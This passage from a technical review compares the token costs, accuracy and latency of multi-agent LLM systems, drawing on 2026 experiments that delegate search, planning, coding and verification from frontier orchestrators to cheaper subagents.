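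A model with a lower list price can cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but running all nine sets cost a total of $643 with Flash and $527 with GPT-5.2, because Flash wrote about 208 million reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 wrote about 34 million. On one competition problem that both solved in much the same way, Flash used 11,749 reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 used 461. When Chen and colleagues left reasoning tokens out of the bill, 70% of these price reversals disappeared.

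These were single questions, without the rereading that agents do. The results don't suggest that small models usually lose their price advantage. GPT-5 Mini cost $53, a tenth of GPT-5.2's total, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $37, compared with $768 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash started with a price advantage of only 4.5 to 1, far less than Haiku 5.5 has over Sonnet or Fable.

The same pattern appears when models work as agents. *TLA-Verus* (2026) tested agents on formal proofs about how programs behave over time. Claude Sonnet 5 cost $8.37 per solved task, more than both Claude Opus 5 ($3.65), whose tokens cost more, and Qwen3.8-flash ($0.50), whose tokens cost much less. On one set of tasks, Sonnet wrote an average of 197,000 reasoning tokens per attempt. Qwen wrote more, 218,000, but its low token price kept its cost per solved task down.

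List prices can also give the wrong cost ranking for two very cheap models. *Switchcraft* (2026), a system that chooses models for tool calls, uses measured costs because list prices proved misleading. Qwen-3.5-9B had the same input price as GPT-5-nano and a lower output price, but cost 29% more per query.

Lowering a model's effort setting reduces the cost of a task, up to a point. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same tasks at different settings. For a fair comparison, they compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every setting. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 5.34 times as much at high effort as at low effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task, partly because it made 28.4 model calls instead of 14.7, which raised its input cost from $0.17 to $0.60.

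Turning reasoning off had a similar effect on Luna. Without reasoning, it averaged 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. A little reasoning before each step evidently saved it many steps. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Willison notes that Haiku 5.5 doesn't allow users to disable reasoning. It runs at medium effort by default.

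For search and lookup, a low reasoning setting is probably the right place to start. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) analyzed 151 benchmark runs and found that extra reasoning tokens helped more on problems that require a chain of inferences than on those that mostly require recall.

### Tokenizers and long prompts

Haiku 5.5 uses the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) as the larger current Claude models, so the comparison with Sonnet 5.5 needs no correction. Comparing Haiku 5.5 with Haiku 4.5 or another company's model requires correcting for the difference in tokenizers.

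The same text takes more tokens on Haiku 5.5, which can also push a prompt over that model's price threshold. Suppose a subagent on Haiku 4.5 reads a 70,000-token prompt for $0.07. On Haiku 5.5, the same prompt is about 91,000 tokens and costs $0.009, or 87% less. An 80,000-token prompt costs $0.08 on Haiku 4.5, but on Haiku 5.5 it grows to 104,000 tokens, crosses the threshold and costs $0.052, only 35% less.

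Anthropic counts cached text toward the 100,000-token threshold and charges the higher price for the whole request, including the cached part. An agent that passes the threshold therefore stays at the higher price for every later step unless the harness shortens its context.

This makes a small model less attractive for doing long jobs alone. If Haiku 5.5 did all 100 steps in the example, it would cross the threshold after 41 steps and cost $0.61 in total. A Sonnet orchestrator with Haiku subagents would cost $0.43, even though Sonnet's tokens cost 20 times as much as Haiku's at its lower rate. GPT-6 Luna, which has a threshold of 272,000 tokens, would do the same 100 steps for $0.15.

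### When the orchestrator repeats the work

An orchestrator can undo much of the saving by opening the files itself to check its subagents' work. If the Sonnet orchestrator in the example takes 30 extra steps to check what the five subagents found, the total rises from $0.43 to $0.96. If it repeats all 70 of their steps, the job costs $1.95, slightly more than without subagents. Wrong reports add further costs, which depend on how often they occur and whether the orchestrator detects them.

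Martin warns that the orchestrator's cache may expire while it waits for a subagent, because the standard five minutes run from the start of the orchestrator's last request. The orchestrator then has to cache its context again at 1.25 times the input price. With a context of 50,000 tokens on Sonnet, reading it at the next step costs $0.125 instead of $0.005. If five slow subagents run one after another and the cache expires each time, the extra $0.60 cancels most of what the lower price saved. If they run at the same time, the cache expires at most once, and the one-hour cache usually prevents even that, though storing text in it costs more.

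A subagent can also waste tokens on a subtask it cannot solve. Bai and colleagues found that on 100 problems that none of their eight models solved, the agents kept searching and retrying instead of giving up. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on those problems than on the ones every model solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. A limit on the number of steps caps this token use, and an orchestrator could set a low limit for a subagent that should need only a dozen steps.

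Some of these costs are hard to predict for a single task. When Bai and colleagues ran the same model on the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. They also asked the models to inspect each problem and estimate their token use before starting. The estimates were usually too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39. An orchestrator's own forecast of a subtask's cost is therefore a weak basis for deciding whether to delegate it, and average costs from earlier runs of similar work are probably a better one.

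## Which work a small model can take over

Whether a small model performs well enough to save money depends on the job the orchestrator gives it. That job might be finding the code behind a bug, running tests, writing a module or checking someone else's module, and experiments from 2026 show that small models do much better at some of these than at others.

### Investigating and running tests

Lingwei Gu and Jimmy Lin built *Delegent*, which runs Claude Code's subagents on a small local model, to test whether such a model can do a frontier model's routine work. For search, they added a tool that lets the frontier model delegate one narrow job, such as finding or checking a fact. The small model searches a collection of documents and returns an answer with quotations, sources and a confidence level. The harness then records whether each quotation appears word for word in the cited document.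 The frontier model always produces the final code or answer.

GPT-6.1 Sol was the lead agent in the main experiments, and the subagents ran on either Qwen3.8-27B, which needs a workstation GPU, or MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop. Gu and Lin drew coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, a benchmark of original engineering tasks that take an agent much longer. A task counted as solved if the final code passed hidden tests. For comparison, Sol did the same tasks with Claude Code's ordinary subagents, which also ran on Sol.

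| Task set | Subagents run on | Solved | Sol's cost per task | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | Sol | 46 | $0.24 | $0.24 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 46 | $0.11 | $0.14 |
| | MiniCPM5-2B | 47 | $0.13 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (75 tasks) | Sol | 63 | $0.62 | $0.62 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | $0.23 | $0.27 |
| | MiniCPM5-2B | 62 | $0.27 | – |
| DeepSWE (50 tasks) | Sol | 29 | $2.11 | $2.11 |
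| | Qwen3.8-27B | 29 | $0.70 | $0.81 |
| | MiniCPM5-2B | 30 | $0.71 | – |

On DeepSWE, the total cost per solved task fell from $3.64 to $1.39 with Qwen, including Qwen's usage at a commercial provider's prices. No provider sells access to MiniCPM5-2B, so there is no total for it. Across all three sets, Sol solved 138 tasks by itself, 138 with Qwen and 139 with MiniCPM, though samples of 50 or 75 tasks can't rule out a small loss of quality.

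The small models read a lot and wrote very little. On an average DeepSWE task, Qwen's subagents searched the code about 24 times, read about 30 files or parts of files, ran the tests 12 times and ran five scripts of their own. They wrote about four files, nearly all of them throwaway scripts. Sol ran the tests only once or twice per task, compared with about eight times before. MiniCPM worked similarly but made more calls (106 per task, against Qwen's 82), and in 9 of the 50 runs it also edited the source code.

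Delegation saved more on longer jobs. On tasks that Sol could finish in fewer than 25 calls, it typically cut Sol's cost to about 60% of what it had been, but raised it on 11% of those tasks. On tasks that took Sol more than 200 calls, it cut the cost to about a quarter and never raised it. This is expected, since the orchestrator rereads its whole context at every step.

On 694 search questions, Sol answered 663 correctly both with and without Qwen's help, but the help cut its cost from 9.1 cents per question to 3.7 cents. The saving depended on how the documents reached the model. On one set, Sol could use a command that returned only the matching lines of a file, and its cost fell to 63% of what it was without Qwen. On the others, a search engine returned whole documents, and the cost fell to between 25% and 31%.

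The search figures leave out the cost of running Qwen, which made an average of 194 calls per question to save four calls to Sol. At that rate, the saving disappears if a Qwen call costs more than about 0.03 cents. In the coding experiments, a call cost roughly 0.1 cents at the provider's prices. Qwen reasoned before acting on the coding tasks but not on the search questions, so its search calls were probably cheaper, but perhaps still above 0.03 cents. The search result is therefore useful mainly to people who already own a GPU that can run Qwen.

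Claude Opus 5.5 saved much less than Sol when it led the same DeepSWE tasks. Averaged over the two small models, its cost fell to 69% of what it was alone, while Sol's fell to 34%. Sol works in a long loop of editing, testing and fixing, and took 84 turns per task without a small model. Opus planned first and took only 18, so it had less to hand over. It used the subagents mainly to learn about the code before its first edit, and wrote them briefs of about 130 words, compared with Sol's 45. Opus solved 34 of the 50 tasks alone and an average of 38 with a small model, though Gu and Lin don't claim that delegation improves results.

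### The instruction to the orchestrator

Gu and Lin also gave the orchestrator a short instruction. They explained that subagents are cheap and that the orchestrator rereads the whole conversation at each of its own steps. They told it to delegate investigation and testing but make the code changes itself. They also told it to ask for reports of at most 150 words, not to use the harness's task list, and to check any fact that its fix depends on, because reports can be wrong.

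They ran the 50 DeepSWE tasks with and without this instruction. Costs in the table exclude the small model and are relative to Sol with Sol subagents and no instruction.

| Subagents run on | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 29 solved, 100% | 34 solved, 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 solved, 55% | 29 solved, 33% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 22 solved, 51% | 30 solved, 34% |

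Sol solved seven fewer tasks when the subagents were switched to MiniCPM without the instruction, but no fewer when the instruction was included. Without it, Sol was presumably giving the 2-billion-parameter model coding work that it couldn't do. The result with Qwen, the stronger model, fits that explanation, since Sol lost only one task without the instruction. The difference of eight tasks between the two MiniCPM runs could still partly be chance.

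Gu and Lin attribute about three fifths of the saving to the instruction and two fifths to the small model. The instruction, which is free, lowered the cost from 100% to 60% on its own, and replacing Sol's subagents with Qwen then took off another 27 points. But this split depends on which change comes first. Switching to Qwen first saves 45 points and then adding the instruction saves another 22, so in that order Qwen accounts for two thirds of the saving.

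The table also gives a reason to keep strong subagents. With the instruction, the all-Sol team solved 34 tasks, five more than the team with Qwen. It cost about $1.27 per task instead of $0.81, so each additional solved task cost about $4.60. Many companies would gladly pay that if the five-task difference wasn't luck.

### Planning, writing and checking a program

Delegent's instruction fixed in advance what the small models would do. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) compared several kinds of work by moving the subagents from one stage of a job to another. It used the benchmark from *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026). Each of the benchmark's 200 tasks gives an agent a finished program and its documentation, but no source code. The programs range from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg. The agent may run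 the program but not take it apart, and must write a new one that behaves the same way. Hidden tests then compare the two.

The orchestrator in the main experiments was GPT-5.6 Sol. Samway and colleagues told it to use subagents in one stage only and to do the rest itself:

- In planning, the subagents tried out the original program and reported how it behaved.
- In implementation, each subagent wrote part of the new program.
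- In verification, the subagents looked for faults in what the orchestrator had written.

In a fourth arrangement, the orchestrator could delegate in all three stages. The subagents ran either on Sol or on GPT-5.6 Luna, whose tokens cost about a twentieth as much at the time.

To compare arrangements with different costs, Samway and colleagues measured the reward gained per added dollar. Reward is the average score on the hidden tests, given here in points out of 100:

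efficiency = (team's reward − single agent's reward) / (team's cost − single agent's cost)

They report the result as points gained per extra $100 spent over the whole benchmark. Sol alone scored 57.7 points at $0.38 per task. With Sol subagents for planning, the team scored 63.6 points at $1.24 per task. The extra $0.86 per task adds up to $172 over all 200 tasks, so the gain of 5.9 points works out to 3.4 points per $100. The table gives the results for teams in which the orchestrator kept working while its subagents ran. The efficiencies are calculated from rounded costs.

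| Stage delegated | Sol subagents: reward, cost per task | Points per added $100 | Luna subagents: reward, cost per task | Points per added $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Sol alone) | 57.7, $0.38 | – | 57.7, $0.38 | – |
| Planning | 63.6, $1.24 | 3.4 | 60.5, $0.50 | 12 |
| Implementation | 59.3, $0.84 | 1.7 | 56.3, $0.45 | −10 |
| Verification | 59.1, $1.15 | 0.9 | 58.1, $0.48 | 2 |
| All three | 63.2, $2.55 | 1.3 | 58.1, $0.72 | 0.6 |

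Planning was the best use of subagents with either model. Delegating all three stages to Sol subagents cost twice as much as delegating planning alone and didn't raise the reward. With Luna as the planner, the team achieved 47.5% of the all-Sol planning team's gain (2.8 of 5.9 points) for 13.9% of its added cost ($0.12 of $0.86).

When Luna worked on implementation, the team scored only 1.4 points lower than Sol alone, but it also cost more. Luna scored just 37.4 points on its own, so each module it wrote was probably worse than what Sol would have written. A planner's report can also contain mistakes, but Sol decides how to use it and writes the program itself.

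The efficiency figures for Luna need careful interpretation because the added cost in the denominator is very small. When the orchestrator waited for its subagents instead of working alongside them, Luna planners added only about two cents per task. Their efficiency rose to 51 points per $100, even though their gain of 2.4 points was slightly smaller than in the other arrangement. The measure helps show which stage repays additional spending, but not how large an improvement a developer can get, and Sol planners still produced better programs.

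### The orchestrator and the number of subagents

Cheap subagents didn't make up for a weak orchestrator. Samway and colleagues used Luna planners throughout and measured 42.5 points with Luna as the orchestrator, 51.6 with Terra (the middle model), and 60.5 with Sol. Sol working alone scored 57.7, well ahead of Terra with Luna planners. The Terra team cost $0.20 per task, about half as much as Sol alone, so it might still suit someone who can accept the lower score.

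Samway and colleagues ran teams of 2, 4, 8 and 16 Luna subagents under Sol, once each. The reward kept rising as planners were added, by 2.2 points from 2 to 16 planners (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 3.5). Implementers and verifiers improved the result up to four subagents, after which the score seemed to fall by about a point.

Their records suggest why. Each planner ran the original program about seven times, regardless of how many planners there were, so 16 planners returned far more information than two (75,000 characters of reports, up from 17,000). Extra implementers added no such information. They divided the same plan into smaller pieces, and Luna's share of the edits rose from 54% to 85%. Sol ran the original program only five or six times to check the combined result, whether it had two or sixteen modules to integrate. The implementers almost never wrote to the same file, so conflicting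 edits don't explain the plateau.

Samway and colleagues report that a team with 16 Luna planners came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. Those figures match a comparison with the all-Sol team that delegated every stage, which cost $2.55 per task. The all-Sol team that delegated only planning scored slightly higher at less than half that price. Compared with that team, the one with 16 Luna planners is still a good bargain, but it saves closer to 40% and scores almost two points lower.

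The ranking of stages also depends on the task. Samway and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on Commit0, in which agents fill in 16 Python libraries. The agent receives the file layout, empty functions and all the unit tests, so most of the planning is already done. Implementation was the best single stage to delegate in eight of ten settings, and planning was never clearly the best. This is weak evidence, because Sol already had a perfect score on 12 of the 16 libraries and each setting ran only once. Still, it makes sense that extra investigators help little when there isn't much left to find out. That may also be why subagents helped so little on the bookkeeping tasks in APEX-Accounting.

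Delegation may also require skills that some cheap models lack. Teams of only Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cost about twice as much as a single Haiku agent on ProgramBench and scored no better. When Samway and colleagues gave agents a tool for messaging each other, Luna subagents got the tool's format wrong or addressed nonexistent agents so often that the harness rejected about half of their calls. When told to delegate throughout, the all-Luna team scored 7.1 points lower with the tool than without it.

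### Subagent size on general questions

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a third experiment, which varied the size of the subagents but used only Qwen3 models. The experiment used GAIA, the 165-question benchmark on which Ruan and colleagues tested AOrchestra. An orchestrator with 8 billion parameters could call three subagents: one searched the web, one wrote and ran Python code, and one read files. Żywot and colleagues tried subagents with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and switched the orchestrator's reasoning on or off.

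| Subagent size (parameters) | Orchestrator without reasoning | Orchestrator with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 7.9% | 23.0% |
| 8 billion | 12.7% | 23.0% |
| 32 billion | 13.3% | 23.6% |

Without reasoning, the orchestrator got eight more questions right with 8-billion-parameter subagents than with the smallest ones, but with reasoning, it got only one more right with subagents almost twenty times as large as the smallest. A 32-billion-parameter orchestrator showed no clear benefit from larger subagents either. With reasoning on for every model, it scored 22.4% with the smallest subagents, 21.2% with the middle size and 23.6% with the largest.

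Reasoning seems to have helped the orchestrator make better requests. With it, the orchestrator made about half as many tool calls, and in the cases that Żywot and colleagues examined, it planned a series of searches instead of accepting the first plausible guess. A small model can carry out a precise search request but may not be able to make up for a vague one.

The system depended on its subagents' work, although their size didn't matter. Its score dropped from 23.0% to 13.3% without the web searcher, and to 16.4% without the file reader. Without the subagent that wrote code, the system got only three fewer questions right on GAIA, and its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 55% to 60%.

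However, these results come from a weak system that answered fewer than a quarter of the questions, while AOrchestra reached 80% with Gemini 3 Flash subagents. If an orchestrator fails on most questions because of its own mistakes, we can't tell what better subagents would contribute. The same 8-billion-parameter model scored 21.8% when it reasoned and used the tools directly, only two questions fewer than with subagents. Żywot and colleagues conclude that orchestrators limit such systems more than subagents do. That seems right for these models, but subagent size could matter more under an orchestrator that makes fewer mistakes.

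### Replacing work or adding to it

In all three experiments, a small model was useful for gathering information that a stronger one then used. Mistakes in this work are easier to handle than mistakes in code. The orchestrator can ignore an irrelevant finding, compare two reports, or open the one line that its fix depends on. Code that a small model writes goes into the finished product, and the orchestrator has to understand it before repairing it.

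In Delegent, small subagents lowered the total cost of coding by 43% to 62% and left quality unchanged. On ProgramBench, however, Sol with Luna planners produced better programs than Sol alone but cost 5% to 32% more, depending on whether Sol waited for the planners.

How much work the strong model did without a small model probably explains most of this. Without one, Sol averaged 176 calls per DeepSWE task, and its own subagents accounted for 53% of the cost, so Qwen could take over a great deal of existing work. On ProgramBench, Sol alone made about 22 tool calls before submitting its program. Luna's planners did extra exploration that Sol would have skipped, which improved the result but replaced very little of Sol's work. Delegent's savings were also smallest on tasks that took Sol fewer than 25 calls.

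The instructions also had different aims. Gu and Lin told Sol to take as few steps of its own as possible, while Samway and colleagues told it to explore, implement and verify thoroughly. A developer who wants a lower bill should therefore give small models work the frontier model already does at length. One who wants better results can have them investigate things nobody would otherwise look into.

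Delegent and Luna also differ on verification, but they tested different jobs. Delegent's small models ran tests successfully, while Luna's verifiers added almost nothing. A repository usually comes with tests, and a subagent only has to run them and report which failed. ProgramBench tasks have no such tests, so a verifier must think of cases the orchestrator overlooked and work out the correct behavior. That takes judgment, which is harder to delegate to a weaker model.

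### When a small model writes the code

The evidence against letting small models write code isn't conclusive. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) built ManagerWorker, in which a cheap model, GPT-5-mini, wrote all the code. The manager, Claude Sonnet 4.6, couldn't open the repository. It read the bug report, asked GPT-5-mini to investigate two or three specific points, and then wrote a plan that named the files and, where possible, the exact text to replace. GPT-5-mini made the change, and Sonnet reviewed it and could send it back up to twice.

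Liu tested this on 200 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of the real software bugs behind SWE-bench Verified:

| Arrangement | Solved |
|---|---|
| Sonnet manages, GPT-5-mini investigates and writes | 62% |
| Sonnet alone | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini works freely, Sonnet only reviews | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 51% |

The first two results are too close to tell apart, but GPT-5-mini clearly did better with a manager than alone. Liu estimates that Sonnet used about 6,600 tokens per bug instead of 30,000, while GPT-5-mini used about 60,000. Liu guessed these figures from typical prompt lengths, so they don't establish how much money the system would actually save.

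Sonnet helped mostly by directing the work, since reviewing it afterward added only two points. The extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement. When GPT-5-mini managed another copy of itself through the same steps, the pair solved 21 of 50 bugs, one fewer than GPT-5-mini solved on its own. The managing copy wrote plausible plans that included nonexistent file paths or misidentified the bug's cause, and the worker carried them out.

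GPT-5-mini probably succeeded where Luna failed because its job was much smaller. A bug in SWE-bench Lite usually needs one short patch to a program that already works, and Sonnet had often spelled out most of the change. Luna had to write whole parts of a new program that would fit together with parts written by others. Even on small patches, GPT-5-mini's results depended on how it was instructed. When the assignment was vague, it sometimes described its plan and then stopped. It did best when it could use its own judgment on the first attempt and then had to follow the manager's corrections exactly. It solved 32 of 50 sampled bugs this way, compared with 26 when it had to follow instructions strictly from the start and 27 when it could use its own judgment throughout.

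*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar division of labor that raised costs. A frontier model read the repository, gave a limited coding job to a cheap model on local hardware, and used the result only if it was suitable. In all five categories of task, the frontier model's cost per verified solution was lowest when it did the work itself. In a second set of tasks, delegating to a Nemotron model cost 8.6 times as much as using the frontier model alone, even without counting the cost of the small model. Describing the job, reviewing the code and recovering from failures used more of the frontier model's tokens than writing the code would have.

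This frontier model had read the repository before it delegated anything, whereas Liu's manager never read it. Reading accounts for most of an agent's bill, so an orchestrator that reads the repository itself and delegates only the writing still incurs most of the cost, plus the cost of briefing the subagent and reviewing its work.

### Planners and executors in five fields

In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler division of work in more fields, using a benchmark suite called AgentCARD. A planner writes a short plan, and an executor then makes all the tool calls and produces the result. The planners on ProgramBench instead investigated and reported back to the orchestrator. Because the executor reads everything the tools return, it typically cost about six times as much as the planner. Using a cheap model as the executor therefore saves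 the most money, if that model can do the job.

To find out whether a stronger model helps more as the planner or the executor, Jiang and colleagues took a small and a larger model from the same family and tried all four combinations. For each role, they averaged the gain from upgrading that role's model when the other role used the small model and when it used the larger one. On FinanceBench, which asks questions about companies' financial documents, a larger executor raised accuracy from 28.7% to 60.0% with the small planner and from 20.0% to 57.3% with the larger one, an average gain of 34.3 points.

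| Benchmark | Both small | Larger planner only | Larger executor only | Both larger | Average gain: planner, executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench (patient records) | 60.0% | 88.0% | 62.0% | 92.0% | +29.0, +3.0 |
| SWE-bench Lite (software bugs) | 28.2% | 40.3% | 19.8% | 47.6% | +20.0, −0.5 |
| MCP-Atlas (general tool use) | 18.7% | 24.6% | 38.8% | 29.8% | −1.5, +12.6 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (mathematics with Python) | 50.0% | 43.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | −3.1, +28.1 |
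| FinanceBench (financial documents) | 28.7% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 57.3% | −5.7, +34.3 |

The models were Qwen3.5 with 4 and 27 billion parameters, except on MCP-Atlas and IMO-AnswerBench, where they were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. On the medical tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model executed the work well once a larger model had planned it, because the hardest part was choosing the right query. On the financial questions, it was weak at finding and using figures in the documents, and no plan made up for that.

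Gathering information is therefore sometimes too hard for a very small model. Dividing the work into short, separate jobs can help, as it did for the 3-billion-parameter models in Minions.

Size also matters among small models. With Claude Opus 4.6 as planner, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen answered 80.6% of the mathematics questions at $0.11 each, while Opus in both roles answered 80.2% at $1.28 each. On the software bugs, with GPT-5.4 as planner, the same Qwen model solved only 39.8% and the 4-billion-parameter version 27.5%, compared with 68.2% for GPT-5.4 in both roles. These low scores fit the poor results of Luna's implementers, since an AgentCARD executor has to write the whole fix from a short plan.

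MiniMax-M2.7, another cheap model, did much better. It solved 76.2% of the same bugs when GPT-5.4 did the planning, more than GPT-5.4 solved in both roles, but only 20.2% when it planned its own work. A cheap model can evidently write good code if it is given the right plan. At $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens, MiniMax was the cheapest model that Jiang and colleagues used through a provider, although it is larger than the 4-to-27-billion-parameter range.

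Jiang and colleagues also tried adding a model that checked the plan before the executor started. On MCP-Atlas, accuracy rose from 69.9% to 83.8% when GPT-5.4 checked plans by GLM-5.1, a weaker planner. It fell from 80.4% to 75.3% when GLM-5.1 checked plans by GPT-5.4. A small model can still help by checking plans if the planner is weak enough. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen raised accuracy on FinanceBench from 53.3% to 62.7% by checking MiniMax's plans.

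Some pairings failed for no obvious reason. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 each solved about two thirds of the software bugs when acting as both planner and executor, but together they solved only 32% when Opus planned and GLM executed. On MCP-Atlas, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen scored between 62.5% and 69.5% as the executor for three planners, but 28.4% for the fourth. A small model that works well under one orchestrator may therefore not work well under another.

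## Speed and parallel work

Every step that any model takes adds to the cost of a task, but subagents can run simultaneously, so a step delays the result only if other work has to wait for it. A small model could speed up a task by finishing each step faster or by running as several copies at once. However, teams with small subagents have often been slower than the orchestrator alone.

### The longest chain of steps

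The time for one step of an agent's loop has three parts:

step time = time to first token + output tokens / output speed + tool time

The time to first token is the delay before a reply begins. It includes network delay, any wait in the provider's queue and the time the model takes to process the prompt, which prompt caching usually shortens. Output speed is measured in tokens per second, and reasoning counts as output. Tool time is how long the harness takes to run a search or a test.

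Suppose a frontier model takes 2 seconds to start, writes 300 tokens at 60 per second and calls a search that runs for 1 second. The step takes 8 seconds. A small model that starts in half a second and writes 200 tokens per second finishes the same step in 3 seconds. If the tool were a test suite that runs for a minute, the step would take 67 seconds with the frontier model and 62 with the small one, so the choice of model would hardly affect the speed.

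For a whole task, Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, use the longest path through its steps:

task time = the largest sum of step times along any chain of dependent steps

Making a subagent faster shortens the whole task only if that subagent is on the slowest chain of steps in which each step needs the previous one's result. If six subagents run in parallel, and five finish in 10 seconds while the sixth takes a minute, speeding up the five doesn't make the task finish sooner.

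### Twenty-four searches

Suppose a frontier model has to make 24 searches at 8 seconds each, one after another. It could instead give six small subagents four searches each, at 3 seconds per search. Writing the briefs and reading the reports takes 18 seconds. The table shows this arrangement and several variations.

| Arrangement | Searches in sequence | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model alone | 24 at 8 s | 192 s |
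| Six frontier subagents in parallel | 4 at 8 s, plus 18 s | 50 s |
| Six small subagents in parallel | 4 at 3 s, plus 18 s | 30 s |
| Same, but each needs three times the steps | 12 at 3 s, plus 18 s | 54 s |
| Same, but one GPU serves them in turn | 24 at 3 s, plus 18 s | 90 s |
| Three times the steps and one GPU | 72 at 3 s, plus 18 s | 234 s |

Most of the time saved comes from running subagents in parallel. Six frontier subagents save 142 seconds, and replacing them with small ones saves another 20 seconds. If the small models need three times as many steps, they are slightly slower than frontier subagents. If they also share one GPU that handles a single subagent at a time, the entire time saving disappears. This last case is deliberately pessimistic, because serving software can usually process several requests together, though each then runs more slowly.

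A small model can realistically need three times as many steps as a larger one. When Samway and colleagues ran single agents on ProgramBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 169 tool calls per task and Claude Opus 4.7 made 59. Haiku was quicker per call (about 6 seconds, against nearly 10 for Opus) but slower per task (16.9 minutes, against 9.6). A cheaper model can also be slower per call. GPT-5.6 Terra took 3.1 minutes per task, while the more expensive Sol took 1.9 minutes and made slightly more calls.

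### Waiting for the slowest subagent

The example also assumes that the six subagents finish together. If one needs 20 searches instead of four, the total rises from 30 to 78 seconds, and the other five are idle for most of that time. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents from small models, therefore recommends parallel work mainly for subtasks of similar length. When a few long subtasks make up most of the work, running all the subtasks in sequence is often about as fast.

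Running more subagents at once doesn't guarantee a faster result. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators and measured each one's parallelism gain, the time the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it took. (The six small subagents in the example have a gain of 3, because 90 seconds of work takes 30.) Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running on average, but its gain was no higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with a moderate number of subagents. *SwarmBench* attributes the difference to how well the orchestrator divided the work, since some models repeated subtasks or waited unnecessarily.

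An orchestrator can also stop waiting once it has enough results. Shi and colleagues trained a system to shorten the longest chain, and added a small program that checks after each result whether to keep waiting, based on how many agents have finished, how closely their answers agree and how hard the question looks. On grade-school mathematics problems, the system took 11.7 seconds per question, compared with 32.3 for the fastest of three rival multi-agent systems, at about the same accuracy (roughly 93%). A single model answering directly took less than half as long, at 5.4 seconds, but got only 87% right.

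### Blocking and asynchronous scheduling

Under blocking scheduling, the orchestrator pauses until its subagents report back, though subagents started in the same turn still run in parallel. Under asynchronous scheduling, the orchestrator keeps working, and the harness adds each report to the next tool result the orchestrator reads. Blocking leaves the orchestrator idle but ensures that it has the full results before it continues. Asynchronous reports can arrive at an awkward moment, or after the orchestrator has made a decision that needed them.

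Samway and colleagues found that teams with Sol in every role took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as a single agent when the orchestrator waited, and 1.4 to 3.1 times as long when it didn't. The table gives average minutes per task with Sol as the orchestrator.

| Work delegated | Sol alone | Sol subagents: blocking, asynchronous | Luna subagents: blocking, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol decides (minimal instructions) | 1.9 | 6.5, 2.6 | 4.2, 2.3 |
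| Planning only | 2.5 | 4.7, 5.1 | 3.7, 3.3 |
| Planning, implementation and verification | 2.5 | 9.5, 7.6 | 6.1, 4.5 |

Using Luna for the subagents made every team faster, but no team was as fast as Sol alone, because the extra exploring and checking lengthened the chain of steps. Luna planners added about 50 seconds per task in the asynchronous setting, which seems a modest delay given the better programs they led to.

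Asynchronous scheduling saved the most time under minimal instructions, but it also lowered the all-Sol team's score by about 6 points. In the runs that Samway and colleagues inspected, the orchestrator often acted on partial results or ended the task before its subagents had finished. The loss disappeared when the instructions required the orchestrator to collect every report first, although waiting for the reports gives up some of the speed. Asynchronous scheduling had little to offer for planning, presumably because Sol needed the planners' findings before it could start writing.

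### Building software in parallel

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar comparison in Codex, where Sol could decide how to delegate. The comparison used 30 tasks drawn at random from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo, which asks an agent to build a Python library from a written specification.

| | Sol alone | With Luna subagents | With Sol subagents |
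|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo: minutes | 26.6 | 33.7 | 19.3 |
| NL2Repo: hidden tests passed | 67.7% | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| ProgramBench: minutes | 39.3 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| ProgramBench: hidden tests passed | 76.2% | 74.0% | 77.4% |

Luna subagents saved 11 minutes on ProgramBench but made the work slower on the other benchmark. On ProgramBench, the team scored about two points lower than Sol alone and cost slightly more. The score differences are small compared with the variation between two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task, which averaged about 7 points. The times are much longer than those Samway and colleagues reported, at least partly because Sol ran at a much higher effort setting.

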